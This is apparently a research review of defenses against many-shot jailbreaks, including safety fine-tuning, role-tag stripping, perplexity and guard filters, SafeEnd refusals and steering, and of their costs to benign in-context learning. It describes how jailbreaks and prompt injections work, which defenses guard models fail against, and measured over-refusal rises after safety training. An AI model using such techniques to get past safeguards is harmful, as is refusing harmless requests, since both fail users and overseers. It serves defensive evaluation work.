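MUSE lost less than MTSA on every benchmark and gave slightly more protection. Against the many-shot attack on HarmBench, MTSA cut the success rate from 63.5% to 28.0% on Llama and from 39.5% to 16.5% on Qwen. MUSE cut it to 25.0% on Llama and 14.5% on Qwen.

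All 28 scores went down, so the trained models probably got worse. If the training had done no harm, some scores should have gone up. Several of these losses are small enough to be noise, though, and both models score close to chance on LongBench v2. Another run of the same methods might also produce smaller losses.

MUSE also made the models refuse more harmless requests:

| Over-refusal test | Llama, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
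|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 9.0% → 28.0% | 19.3% → 25.6% |
| OKTest | 8.0% → 17.0% | 1.6% → 11.6% |

The 19-point rise on XSTest would be too large for chance even on a test of 100 prompts. It doesn't contradict Yan, Zeng and colleagues, who didn't include an over-refusal test in their main experiments. You might also expect the rise, because the training pairs come from attack conversations, including early turns where the user may be asking an innocent question about chemistry. MTSA mixes in harmless prompts and rewards helpfulness, which should reduce over-refusal, but Chen and colleagues give no over-refusal figures for it.

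### Why the results differ

The two papers' results for MUSE disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found a clear drop on MT-Bench for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.43 in one and 0.5 in the other. Qwen2.5-7B, the only model both papers tested, lost 2.0 points on GSM8K in the original paper and 2.8 in the later one. The GPQA results are harder to reconcile, since Qwen gained 0.9 points in the original paper and lost 4.0 in the later one. But the undefended model's GPQA score also differed by 7 points between the papers, so the two teams must have run the test differently.

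The two papers tested MTSA on different models. Most of the losses in the later comparison are in mathematics and long documents, which Guo and colleagues didn't test in their main experiments.

Another likely reason is that researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Guo and colleagues compared MTSA with two earlier training methods on Zephyr. HARM lost 0.41 points on MT-Bench and MART lost 0.30, while MTSA gained 0.02. When Chen and colleagues tested MTSA as a rival to their own method, it lost 0.6. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that settings chosen only for performance on a new task can cause severe forgetting, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning can learn the task and keep old abilities if researchers tune it for both. A team acting in good faith could easily produce losses that a method's inventors avoided, if it adjusts the baseline until it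 stops attacks without also checking what the model forgets.

The data may also differ. Both methods create their training conversations by attacking a model, so the conversations depend on which model, attacker and harmful goals a team uses.

The undefended scores that Chen and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, GPQA and MT-Bench match, after rounding, the MUSE paper's scores for the older Llama-3-8B. The two papers share no other benchmarks. The match could be a coincidence, but if the baseline scores belong to the older model, the reported losses partly reflect the difference between two versions of Llama. Ackerman and Panickssery measured a higher MT-Bench score for Llama-3.1-8B, which fits that explanation, although their setup may have differed. The Qwen scores don't show this pattern, so they are safer to rely on.

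### Why a general loss leaves the question open

Suppose a model's accuracy at sorting complaints rises from 40% with one example to 80% with 64. Safety training then takes 3 points off its GSM8K score. At least three outcomes are possible for the sorting task:

| After safety training | 1 shot | 64 shots | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning unchanged | 37% | 77% | 40 points |
| Learning weaker | 37% | 65% | 28 points |
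| Examples make up the loss | 37% | 80% | 43 points |

The GSM8K score is the same in all three cases. The first would happen if the model had become slightly worse at everything. The second could happen if training had taught it to give less weight to earlier turns, which is a sensible response to attacks that build up over a conversation. In the third, the model has forgotten something about the task that the examples can restore.

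### In-context learning before and after ordinary tuning

Studies of ordinary tuning show that the second outcome is a real possibility. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on three sequences of language tasks. They tested each model on four other tasks, with no examples and with five. The five-shot average fell more than the zero-shot average in all 12 combinations of model and sequence. The mean loss was 3.5 points with no examples and 10.7 points with five.

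Llama-2-13B is the most useful case for an evaluator. After two of the three sequences, its zero-shot average rose by 2.4 and 4.7 points, while its five-shot average fell by 4.9 and 4.7, so zero-shot tests alone would have shown an improvement. On Llama-2-7B, five examples originally raised the average from 42.2 to 46.6. After training on classification tasks, they lowered it from 37.7 to 27.0.

Other studies found much less damage. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 21 tasks, mostly with one to five examples. The tuned version scored lower in nine pairs and higher in the other nine. Developers tune these models on a broad mix of data, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained on a few narrow tasks one after another. MTSA and MUSE add narrow training to a finished chat model, so the more worrying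 results from Jiang and colleagues are probably the closer comparison.

The effect of instruction tuning on in-context learning also depends on the task. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks where examples bring out knowledge the model already has from tasks where examples have to override its default predictions, such as predicting how a particular person will answer a survey. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, giving each tuned model the best of three prompt formats. With tuning, accuracy fell significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons on the second kind of task and rose in 7. On tests of general ability, it fell in 2 of 24 and rose in 8.

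This is a problem for anyone relying on general benchmarks, even ones with a few examples in the prompt. Sorting complaints into categories a company invented is the kind of task that suffered. NLL got worse more often than accuracy did. It worsened in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, but in only 11 of 25 for Llama. Part of the decline for Gemma and Qwen is overconfidence, since both tuned models were also less well calibrated. Sorensen and colleagues used prompts of at most 1,024 tokens and averaged over shot counts, so they measured overall performance with examples, not how steeply it improved as examples were added.

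Jiang and colleagues argue that tuning mostly leaves old skills in place but makes the model use the wrong one. Their evidence uses function vectors, which summarize the task a model has inferred from its prompt. To compute one, they find the ten attention heads whose normal activity does most to restore the right answer when the labels in the prompt are scrambled, then add up those heads' average outputs. When they penalized changes to these vectors during training, the models kept more of their general ability and in-context learning. If safety training damages these abilities in the same way, a similar penalty might prevent some of the damage.

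Lee and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution, training only the value matrix and freezing the parts of attention that determine how much weight each example gets. In their simplified model with a very long prompt, this adds 1/(d + 4)² as much error as full fine-tuning, where d is the number of input features, or 1/81 as much when d = 5. Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern on MMLU. Full fine-tuning on humanities questions lowered its seven-shot accuracy, while value-only tuning preserved it and improved zero-shot accuracy about as much as full fine-tuning did.

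These experiments didn't involve safety training, and none used anything like the number of examples in a many-shot attack. But one of their techniques would be easy to borrow. İrsoy and colleagues scaled instruction tuning up and down without retraining, by mixing the weights of the two versions:

W = W_base + λ (W_tuned − W_base)

For every pair, the best few-shot score came at a λ below 1. On Llama-3.1-8B it was 62.4 at λ = 5/8, compared with 61.2 for the fully tuned model, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 5.6 points. The best of nine settings was chosen on the same tasks used to report the results, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. If an undefended model replaced the base and its MTSA or MUSE version replaced the tuned model, λ would control the strength of the defense. An evaluator could then adjust λ to match the two methods' protection before comparing their learning curves.

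## Checking role-tag removal and prompt filters, alone and with fine-tuning

Stripping role tags and filtering prompts don't change the model's weights, so they can affect in-context learning only on the prompts they edit or block. But a long list of harmless examples written as dialogue looks a lot like a many-shot jailbreak, so it is more likely than most prompts to be edited or blocked. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a learning curve for harmless examples after stripping or filtering.

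### What stripping does to a harmless prompt

A chat model's software puts role tags around each user message. If the user's text contains the same tags, the model may process a pasted dialogue as real earlier turns, so input sanitization deletes those tags before the software adds its own.

Role-tag removal leaves most prompts unchanged because they contain no tags. The exceptions include examples that a user has written as chat turns, transcripts that a developer has pasted in to find out why a chatbot went wrong, and dialogue data that the model has to label.

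Suppose a bank teaches a model its numbered complaint categories with two examples. If U and A stand for the tags that open a user's and an assistant's turn, the prompt might read:

    U My card hasn't arrived A 31 U I was charged twice A 8 U My PIN is blocked

After stripping, it reads:

    My card hasn't arrived 31 I was charged twice 8 My PIN is blocked

All the labels remain, but the model has to infer that each number belongs to the message before it. A good model would probably do this correctly. Sentence answers would make it harder, because the boundary between each question and its answer would be less clear.

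Stripping role tags does more damage when the tags carry information. If the text is "U I'll call tomorrow A Thanks" and the task is to say who promised to call, stripping the tags removes the information needed to answer.

Some software marks the tags instead of deleting them. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, puts a "user content" marker in front of any line that starts with "user:", "assistant:" or one of three similar words. This keeps the speaker's name, but it also marks ordinary help-desk logs, and a prompt with 64 user-assistant examples would gain 128 markers.

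Customers who build their own products on a model can often avoid having role tags stripped from their examples by sending each example as a separate message, which the model provider's software then tags. But an attacker with the same access can do this too.

### How well stripping protects

Ackerman and Panickssery tested role-tag removal against attacks that replaced the real tags with made-up ones, picked at random for each prompt from a set of plausible-looking tags. The table shows the share of replies judged appropriate under the longest attacks. Ranges span the two judges' results.

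| Attack | Stripping alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful2 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful3 | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Stripping role tags alone stopped almost every attack that used harmful questions, but it did much less against insults. According to the paper's text, stripping flattened the slope on all four datasets, but the table of slopes lists −0.013 for insults both with and without it. The insult attack also kept getting stronger as it got longer. With made-up tags, the share of appropriate replies fell from 49–60% after 4 shots to 27–46% after 48.

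Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the protection comes partly from the 8-billion-parameter model's inability to parse unfamiliar tags. If they are right, the model might also learn less from harmless examples in unfamiliar tags, though nobody has measured this. The insult results suggest that the loss would be partial, because the model clearly still learned from examples in made-up tags. Perhaps it can pick up a rude tone without knowing who is speaking, but needs to see which text is the answer to learn how to answer a certain kind of question. Sorting complaints into numbered categories seems closer to answering questions than to picking up a tone.

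The model may instead understand the made-up tags but no longer mistake the fake assistant's words for its own. This explanation is less worrying because harmless examples would still work as data. An evaluator could distinguish the explanations by giving the original model the same harmless examples with real tags, made-up tags and no tags, and comparing the learning curves. The version without tags matters most for ordinary users, who won't know to invent replacements. Ackerman and Panickssery don't report that version, even for attacks.

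They expect larger models to cope better with unfamiliar tags, which would make stripping less protective. They also note that Anil and colleagues found that sanitization raised the intercept without changing the slope. If stripping protects models by making prompts harder to parse, any harm to learning from harmless examples should shrink along with the protection, so stripping might have little effect of either kind on a current flagship model.

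### The claim about the combination

According to the abstract, the combined defense reduces many-shot attacks "while retaining model performance in benign in-context learning and conversational tasks". The attack results support the claimed reduction in attacks, because they cover the original and fine-tuned models with both real and made-up tags.

The benign tests appear to compare only the original and fine-tuned models. The text and captions for the parity and OR-Bench plots don't mention a sanitized condition, and the tables for MT-Bench and the harmless conversations have no row or column for one. So the claim that the combination preserves in-context learning is based on tests of fine-tuning alone.

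The claim still holds in a narrow sense, because the parity examples have no tags to strip and the fine-tuned model would get the same score with sanitization switched on. For the same reason, the parity task can't be used to measure how much stripping tags harms benign in-context learning.

The two defenses could also cost more together than their separate losses suggest. Because fine-tuning taught the model to disregard a fake assistant in made-up tags, it may discount harmless examples in such tags more than the original model does. The missing test would give both models harmless examples in dialogue form and measure how much each improves between 1 and 64 shots. The results might look like this invented table:

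| Model | Gain with real tags | Gain with made-up tags |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 points | 27 points |
| Fine-tuned | 28 points | 15 points |

Here made-up tags alone lower the score by 4 points and fine-tuning alone lowers it by 3, but the two together lower it by 16. That is 9 points more than the sum of the separate drops, so testing each defense separately would miss it. The evaluator should also run both models without any tags, because stripping removes them from an ordinary user's prompt.

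This model may not need both defenses. Adding stripping to fine-tuning raised the log of the harmful answers' NLL by at most 0.03, and the largest change in the share of appropriate replies was 4 points, on Harmful3. If stripping damages harmless dialogues even slightly, fine-tuning alone might be better.

### Filters that block improbable text

A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token, so a text with an average NLL of 3 has a perplexity of about 20. The filter works best against gibberish strings that attackers find by automated search. A many-shot jailbreak is ordinary prose that gets more predictable as the pattern repeats, so the filter is unlikely to block it.

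Chen and colleagues found that the filter offered little protection. It cut the success rate of the 32-shot attack on HarmBench from 63.5% to 56.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.5% to 35.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. It also lowered scores by only 0.3 to 0.6 points on the six general benchmarks scored in percentages. The researchers did not include the filter in their over-refusal tests.

These losses can be converted into blocking rates if blocked questions count as wrong and the filter blocks easy and hard questions equally often. Llama's score on GSM8K fell from 78.1% to 77.5%, which implies that the filter blocked about 0.8% of the questions. On Loong, which uses long documents, the original score was only 28.4%, so the same 0.6-point loss implies a rate of about 2.1%. The difference between the two rates could easily be noise, but equal losses in points don't mean equal blocking rates.

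None of these benchmarks covers the harmless prompts most likely to set off the filter. For example, most models would assign a very low probability to the text of a vocabulary book for a rare language such as Kalamang, and prompts like this are also where a model depends most on the text it's given.

Blocking can also make a model seem to have stopped learning. If the model gets a share a(n) of answers right with n shots and the filter blocks a share f(n) of prompts regardless of difficulty, the user sees a score of

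a(n) × (1 − f(n))

Suppose accuracy without the filter rises from 61% at 4 shots to 83% at 64, and the filter blocks 1% of the 4-shot prompts and 20% of the 64-shot prompts. If blocked prompts count as wrong, the score rises only from about 60% to 66%, although the model learns as well as before. An evaluator should therefore report the blocking rate at each shot count, along with accuracy on the prompts that got through.

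Anil and colleagues mention a cruder option, limiting the length of the context window, but they would rather avoid it because users would lose the benefits of longer prompts. The loss in performance is easy to estimate from the undefended learning curve. In the same example, a limit that left room for only 4 shots would lower performance by 22 points.

### Production classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers block far fewer prompts than its early prototype did. The deployable version in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a flag rate of 0.05% on queries over a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

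These figures are weak evidence of how often either system blocks long lists of harmless examples. They are shares of all traffic, and some flagged queries were presumably real attacks. Harmless many-shot dialogues are also rare. If one query in 10,000 contained one, blocking every such query would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate. Neither system seems to have a published false-alarm rate for these prompts.

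The 2025 system's design is somewhat reassuring because it relied mainly on its output classifier to stop many-shot jailbreaks. That classifier evaluates only the model's reply, so a harmless reply should pass regardless of the examples before it. The 2026 system evaluates the reply together with the conversation, which helps it catch coded answers but also lets the examples affect the result.

Both systems look for information about weapons, so harmless prompts about chemistry or biology are probably the most at risk of being wrongly flagged. The 2026 system first screens conversations with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's activations. In Anthropic's tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifier models did. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, which should remove many of these false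 alarms. A direct test would be a prompt with 64 harmless chemistry questions and their answers.

### Guard models on long prompts

A guard model is a separate language model that labels a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard setups by hiding a short safe or unsafe passage in Wikipedia text and increasing the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The share of unsafe passages the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe passages they correctly passed fell by only 1.3.

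The typical guard misses more attacks as prompts get longer, without blocking many more harmless ones. But some guards' false-alarm rates rose much more, from 16% to 43% for WildGuard and from 14% to 46% for NemotronGuardV3. At the longest length, many of these two guards' outputs weren't valid verdicts, and Chen, Wu and Hu counted these as errors. A company that blocks a prompt whenever the verdict is invalid would turn away many harmless long prompts. Letting those prompts through instead would give attackers a way past the guard.

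Examples in the prompt can cause these failures. On a set of 320 many-shot jailbreaks, YuFeng-XGuard caught only 10.6%, because 88.1% of its outputs were invalid. Chen, Wu and Hu say the examples hijacked the guard, which is a language model and can learn from the text it is supposed to judge. Harmless examples could presumably do the same. After reading 64 complaints labeled with category numbers, a guard might answer with a number instead of "safe". The test set contains no harmless many-shot prompts, so this remains unknown.

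The same gap makes it hard to judge one of their remedies, which splits a long prompt into chunks, checks each separately and blocks the prompt if the guard flags any chunk. With chunk sizes chosen to suit the prompt's length, all six guards they tried caught every many-shot jailbreak. That result doesn't show whether the method lets benign long prompts through, because a rule that blocked every long prompt would also catch every jailbreak.

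On the Wikipedia test, which does include safe prompts, this method raised the average false-alarm rate from 17% to 29%. The rate generally rose with the number of chunks. With fixed chunks of 512 words, it rose from 14% for one chunk to 35% for 64 chunks. With 64-word chunks, it was 75% for the longest prompts, which had 512 chunks.

Even these figures may be too low for real prompts. Chen, Wu and Hu had already used guard models to screen the Wikipedia text and removed every passage that any of them flagged. Nobody screens a user's examples in this way. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of chunks independently, a harmless prompt with 16 chunks has a 28% chance of being blocked:

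1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

### Evidence from prompt-injection defenses

The closest measured comparison comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document, email or web page that the model processes. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark of 1,168 examples that tests whether a model obeys the hidden instruction, treats it as data or ignores it.

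In one task, the model must list the universities in a document that contains a planted question, "What state is Stanford University in?" If the model treats the question as an instruction, it answers "California". If it treats the question as data, it adds Stanford to the list. If it ignores the question, it leaves Stanford out. An ordinary security test would count the last two outcomes as successes.

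Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of cases in which the model didn't obey the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which it didn't ignore it. They tested 48 configurations of models, defenses and reasoning settings, and none scored high on both. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned:

| Defense | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
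| None | 50.9% | 92.3% |
| ISE | 86.0% | 79.7% |
| ASIDE | 94.3% | 75.3% |
| SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens are almost equally secure, but the model ignored about twice as much of the planted text with DefensiveTokens. Fidelity can also overstate how well a defense works, because refusals and garbled answers don't count as ignoring the text. With ASIDE, the model treated the planted text as data in only 39.6% of cases.

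A loss of in-context learning can be as hard to notice as a sentence missing from a translation. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a plain-language note on the research, describes a translation of product reviews in which one review contains a planted instruction. If the model leaves out the instruction, the rest of the translation still reads fluently.

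The comparison is limited because SecFid measures whether one planted passage affects the output, not whether a model can learn a task from 64 examples. All four defenses also involve extra training, and none simply strips tags. The planted texts were fixed in advance, so security may be lower against an attacker who adapts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) cites an attack with access to the model's internals that succeeded up to 85–95% of the time against SecAlign and a similar defense. It also notes that some prompt-injection defenses depend on marking a separate region of untrusted data. A many-shot jailbreak has no such region because the same user writes the examples and the request.

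*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested a filter that deletes passages containing suspicious keywords or phrases. It cut the rate at which models followed injected instructions from 87.7% to 12.6% and kept 100.0% of the clean characters, probably because ordinary documents contain few passages that resemble these instructions. Harmless many-shot dialogues are harder to separate from many-shot attacks because they share the same format.

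Hermon and colleagues also reduced the loss by training the SecAlign model to prefer treating planted text as data over ignoring it. On editing, a task left out of this training, the model ignored the text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed it less than 1% of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery's training set could similarly include harmless dialogues in made-up tags, each ending with a question that the model can answer only by learning from the examples.

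## Checking added warnings, safety demonstrations and activation steering

Stripping role tags leaves most harmless prompts unchanged, but a defense that adds text to the prompt usually changes all of them. Two such defenses have stopped nearly all many-shot attacks in published tests: a warning before and after the user's text, and SafeEnd, which adds one refused request after the user's question. Chen and colleagues found that SafeEnd barely lowered general benchmark scores, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a learning curve for harmless examples with either defense in use. Activation steering looks worse, because Ackerman and Panickssery found no setting that disrupted the attack without also disrupting normal use of the prompt.

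### The warning

Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 a warning in two parts. In the first, a short paragraph, they told the model that the upcoming question might be a trick but might also be harmless, that it should reflect before answering, and that it was free to refuse. The second part came after the user's text and read "Remember, only reply if it does not conflict with your principles."

This cut the success rate of a 205-shot attack from 61% to 2%, and the rate stayed low at every length tested, from 8 shots up. The main text says these figures are for deceptive requests, while the appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, since the paper also reports a 73% success rate for deceptive requests at 205 shots.

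Anil and colleagues didn't test whether the warning makes the model less useful. They first wanted to know whether any added text could stop the attack, and they left the trade-off with usefulness to future work. No one seems to have measured it since.

Adding a warning may make benign in-context learning somewhat worse. The warning includes an instruction to evaluate the user's intent, so a model that should reply "31" to a customer complaint might first write a sentence about whether the request is safe. The final reminder also comes between the question and the answer. But the warning doesn't add a question-and-answer example that competes with the user's own.

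The closest evidence comes from a defense called Goal Prioritization, which tells the model to put safety first. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it lowered GPT-4o's scores by 1.2 to 2.5 points on the six benchmarks scored in percentages. The instruction may not have caused these losses, because their version also generates and ranks five candidate answers, which adds about 7.5 seconds per query. Goal Prioritization also protected the model much less than the warning did.

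### Refusals placed before the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, introduced In-Context Defense, which puts a few harmful requests and their refusals ahead of the user's prompt. They reported these benign scores:

| Refusals added | GLUE, Vicuna | GLUE, GPT-4 | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
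| None | 70.3 | 88.1 | 6.68 | 8.89 |
| One | 68.4 | 88.7 | 6.78 | 9.17 |
| Two | 69.8 | 89.4 | 6.59 | 9.24 |

GLUE is an older collection of language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Vicuna is an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues conclude that the defense doesn't hurt normal performance, and the table shows no consistent loss. But an average GLUE score doesn't measure whether a model learns from a growing list of examples.

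The defense is also weak against many-shot attacks. With two refusals in front, ten harmful examples still jailbroke Vicuna 56% of the time, compared with 87% without the defense. Anil and colleagues used 20 refusals, written by Claude 2.0 and checked by hand, and the success rate of their 205-shot attack fell only from 61% to 54%. With 256 questions, that difference is about 1.6 standard errors if the two runs are treated as separate samples, though the researchers saw a small reduction at every attack length. More refusals might help, but the researchers consider it impractical to have to adjust a defense to the size of the attack.

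Wei and colleagues measured benign scores with one or two refusal demonstrations, even fewer than in the version that had little effect on the 205-shot attack. Chen and colleagues used ten refusals and found losses of 0.5 to 1.5 points on the percentage benchmarks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o lost 0.2 points, whereas the older GPT-4 gained 0.35 with two refusals.

### SafeEnd

Wei and colleagues suggested in passing that the refusals could go after the conversation instead of before it. SafeEnd does this with a single pair: a request for how to bypass system security checks, and a refusal with advice to follow security guidelines. It uses the same pair for every model, attack and benchmark.

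The pair's position matters a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 32-shot attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the pair at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end.

The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench with each prompt addition, then the range of losses, in percentage points, on the six benchmarks scored as percentages.

| Model | No defense | Ten refusals first | Goal Prioritization | SafeEnd |
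|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0%; 0.5–1.1 | 52.0%; 0.7–1.6 | 4.2%; 0.2–0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0%; 0.7–1.2 | 31.5%; 1.2–2.5 | 3.5%; 0.1–0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7%; 0.7–1.5 | 9.3%; 1.2–2.5 | 4.5%; 0.2–0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8%; 0.7–1.3 | 9.4%; 1.5–2.8 | 4.2%; 0.2–0.7 |

SafeEnd gave the most protection and lowered benchmark scores the least on all four models. On the long-document benchmarks Loong and LongBench v2, Llama lost 0.4 and 0.2 points, GPT-4o lost 0.2 and 0.3, and Gemini lost 0.5 and 0.7. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.1 out of 10 for every model.

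Over-refusal hardly changed either. On XSTest, Llama's rate rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On OKTest, Llama's rose from 8.0% to 8.4%, while Qwen's doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. The added text is short and took about 0.05 seconds to process on Llama.

### Testing the evidence for SafeEnd

These are good results for general ability, but none of them is a separate score for benign in-context learning.

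The summary figure is also flawed because it counts MT-Bench scores, which are out of 10, as percentages. Chen and colleagues report that Llama's average utility fell from 33.9 to 33.6. If the MT-Bench scores are multiplied by ten, the average falls from 43.0 to 42.6, a loss of 0.4 points instead of 0.3. The ranking of the six defenses tested on Llama stays the same.

All 28 of SafeEnd's scores fell, none by more than 0.7 points, which is strangely regular. On GSM8K, Llama's loss of 0.3 points is about four questions out of 1,319. If SafeEnd had changed 40 answers at random, the net change would typically have been about six questions in either direction, and some scores would have gone up. The 28 small losses make more sense if SafeEnd changed very few answers, nearly all for the worse. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed, though that would be easy to add.

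The attack figures for Llama conflict, as those for Qwen do. Llama's undefended attack success rate is 63.5% at 32 shots in the main results, but in the test of longer prompts 63.5% is the peak, reached at 64 shots. SafeEnd still appears protective despite this conflict, because it kept the rate at or below 4.2% for Llama and 3.5% for Qwen at every length up to 256 shots. But comparing defenses at equal attack success requires knowing which attack each one faced.

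### What is the model answering?

With SafeEnd, the user's question is no longer the last thing in the prompt. Chen and colleagues write the defended prompt as (C, x, S*), where C is the earlier context, x is the question and S* is the refused request with its refusal. The model has to answer x even though S* comes after it.

The model evidently answered the questions in the benign benchmarks, because its scores would have collapsed if it had repeated the refusal or discussed system security instead. The paper doesn't include a complete benign prompt, so it's unclear whether the added pair sits inside the user's message or forms separate turns. A model could easily treat the two versions differently, so an evaluator should take the exact format from the released code.

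SafeEnd cut the success rate of Crescendo, which leads a conversation gradually toward a harmful request, from 100.0% to 0.0% on GPT-4o with the AdvBench requests. It reduced the success rate of both multi-turn attacks to 0.0% on all four models. One possible explanation is that, after a long conversation, the model sometimes answers the added request instead of the user's, which the automated judge would count as safe. If this happens during attacks, it could also happen after 64 harmless dialogue turns, and none of the benign tests would detect it, because MT-Bench conversations have only two turns.

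Another detail of the setup may help SafeEnd. Chen and colleagues made every harmful question in their attack start with "How can I", and the added request starts the same way. The added pair therefore looks like the latest entry in the attacker's list, with a different kind of answer. SafeEnd might be less able to interrupt an attack in another format, and it might be more likely to disrupt a harmless list of questions that start with "How can I".

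### How a refusal could interfere with learning

Wei and colleagues explain the effect of refusals by treating the model as a mixture of two ways of answering, one harmful and one safe:

P = λ P_H + (1 − λ) P_S

P_H is the harmful distribution of answers, P_S is the safe one, and λ is the weight on the harmful one before any examples. Each harmful example shifts the odds toward P_H, and each refusal shifts them toward P_S. If every example counts equally and changes the odds by a factor F, then after h harmful examples and s refusals

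odds of a harmful answer = λ/(1 − λ) × F^(h − s)

This fits the weak result for 20 refusals against 205 shots, since 185 harmful examples remain after canceling. It doesn't fit SafeEnd, where one refusal would leave 31 of 32 harmful examples and should barely weaken the attack. The formula also can't explain why the same pair works so much better at the end, so the most recent example must count for far more than the others.

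Chen and colleagues, who compare examples to small steps of fine-tuning, argue that a refusal produces an unusually large step in the opposite direction. They write the total change in the activations at the question x as the sum of the two effects:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

Applied to a benign list, the same sum would add the refusal's push to whatever the user's examples had taught.

But the formula can't be literally right for SafeEnd. In models like Llama, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a refusal that comes after the question can't change the activations at the question. It can only affect what the model computes later, when it starts to reply. This is mildly reassuring for benign learning, because the refusal can't change what the model has learned from 64 labeled complaints by the time it reaches the new one. The reply could still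 go wrong, since it has to be a bare number but follows an example in which a request is answered with a polite sentence.

These accounts predict different patterns of loss, and nobody has tested either prediction. Twenty refusals at the start of a prompt outnumber one benign example but not 64, so they should reduce accuracy most at low shot counts. In the invented complaint-sorting example, the defense might lower accuracy from 52% to 44% at one shot and from 83% to 82% at 64. The gain from examples would rise from 31 points to 38, and an evaluator who compared only the gains would think the defense had improved learning. With SafeEnd, the refusal is always the latest example, so a loss could persist however many examples the user adds.

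A useful control replaces the refused pair with a harmless question and answer, such as one about the capital of France, in the same position. If accuracy falls just as much, the interruption is the problem, but if it falls only with the refusal, the content is. The evaluator should count refusals and misformatted answers separately, because better wording of the added text might fix them without changing what the model has learned.

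### When examples and safety instructions share a prompt

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how examples change the effect of a safety instruction. It tested a role prompt, which tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt, which tells it that its task is to give safe answers. It then added either three ordinary exchanges or three refusals. The table shows the share of safe replies under six kinds of jailbreak, none of them many-shot.

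| Model | Instruction | No examples | Three harmless examples | Three refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Role | 94.6% | 95.2% | 99.1% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | Task | 96.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | Role | 90.8% | 85.8% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Think | Task | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.5% |

Adding three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France and its answer, to the task prompt lowered safety by 21 points on Qwen-7B-Chat. On the reasoning model, even example refusals made the replies less safe.

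Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. They exclude the reasoning model from the average gains they report for role prompts (2.0 and 2.2 points) but include it in the average losses for task prompts. Across all five models in their main comparison, role prompts gain an average of 0.1 points with harmless examples and lose 0.9 with refusals. Averaged over all four datasets, the change was slightly negative for every combination of instruction and examples, with a wide spread.

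The study measured safety and not task learning, so it can't show how much a warning impairs task learning. It does show that a few examples can greatly change a model's response to a safety instruction, in a direction that is hard to predict. *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?* found something similar when it mixed harmless and harmful examples in one prompt. Across four models, the harmless examples sometimes reduced compliance with harmful requests and sometimes increased it, depending on the model. Warnings probably also change the effect of examples, so a test on benign tasks has to include the warning, the examples and the particular model together.

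### Activation steering

Ackerman and Panickssery tried steering before they settled on fine-tuning. They looked for vectors to mark text as coming from the user rather than the model. One was a "self-recognition" vector from their earlier work. They made another by contrasting the model's activations on real user tags and real assistant tags, and a third by contrasting text inside the two kinds of tag. They added these vectors while the model was generating its reply. They also added them to the input, which they call coloring.

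They varied the layer, strength and scaling method. In every combination, the intervention either was too weak to reduce the jailbreaks or "disturbed both the jailbreak attempt and normal in-context processing".

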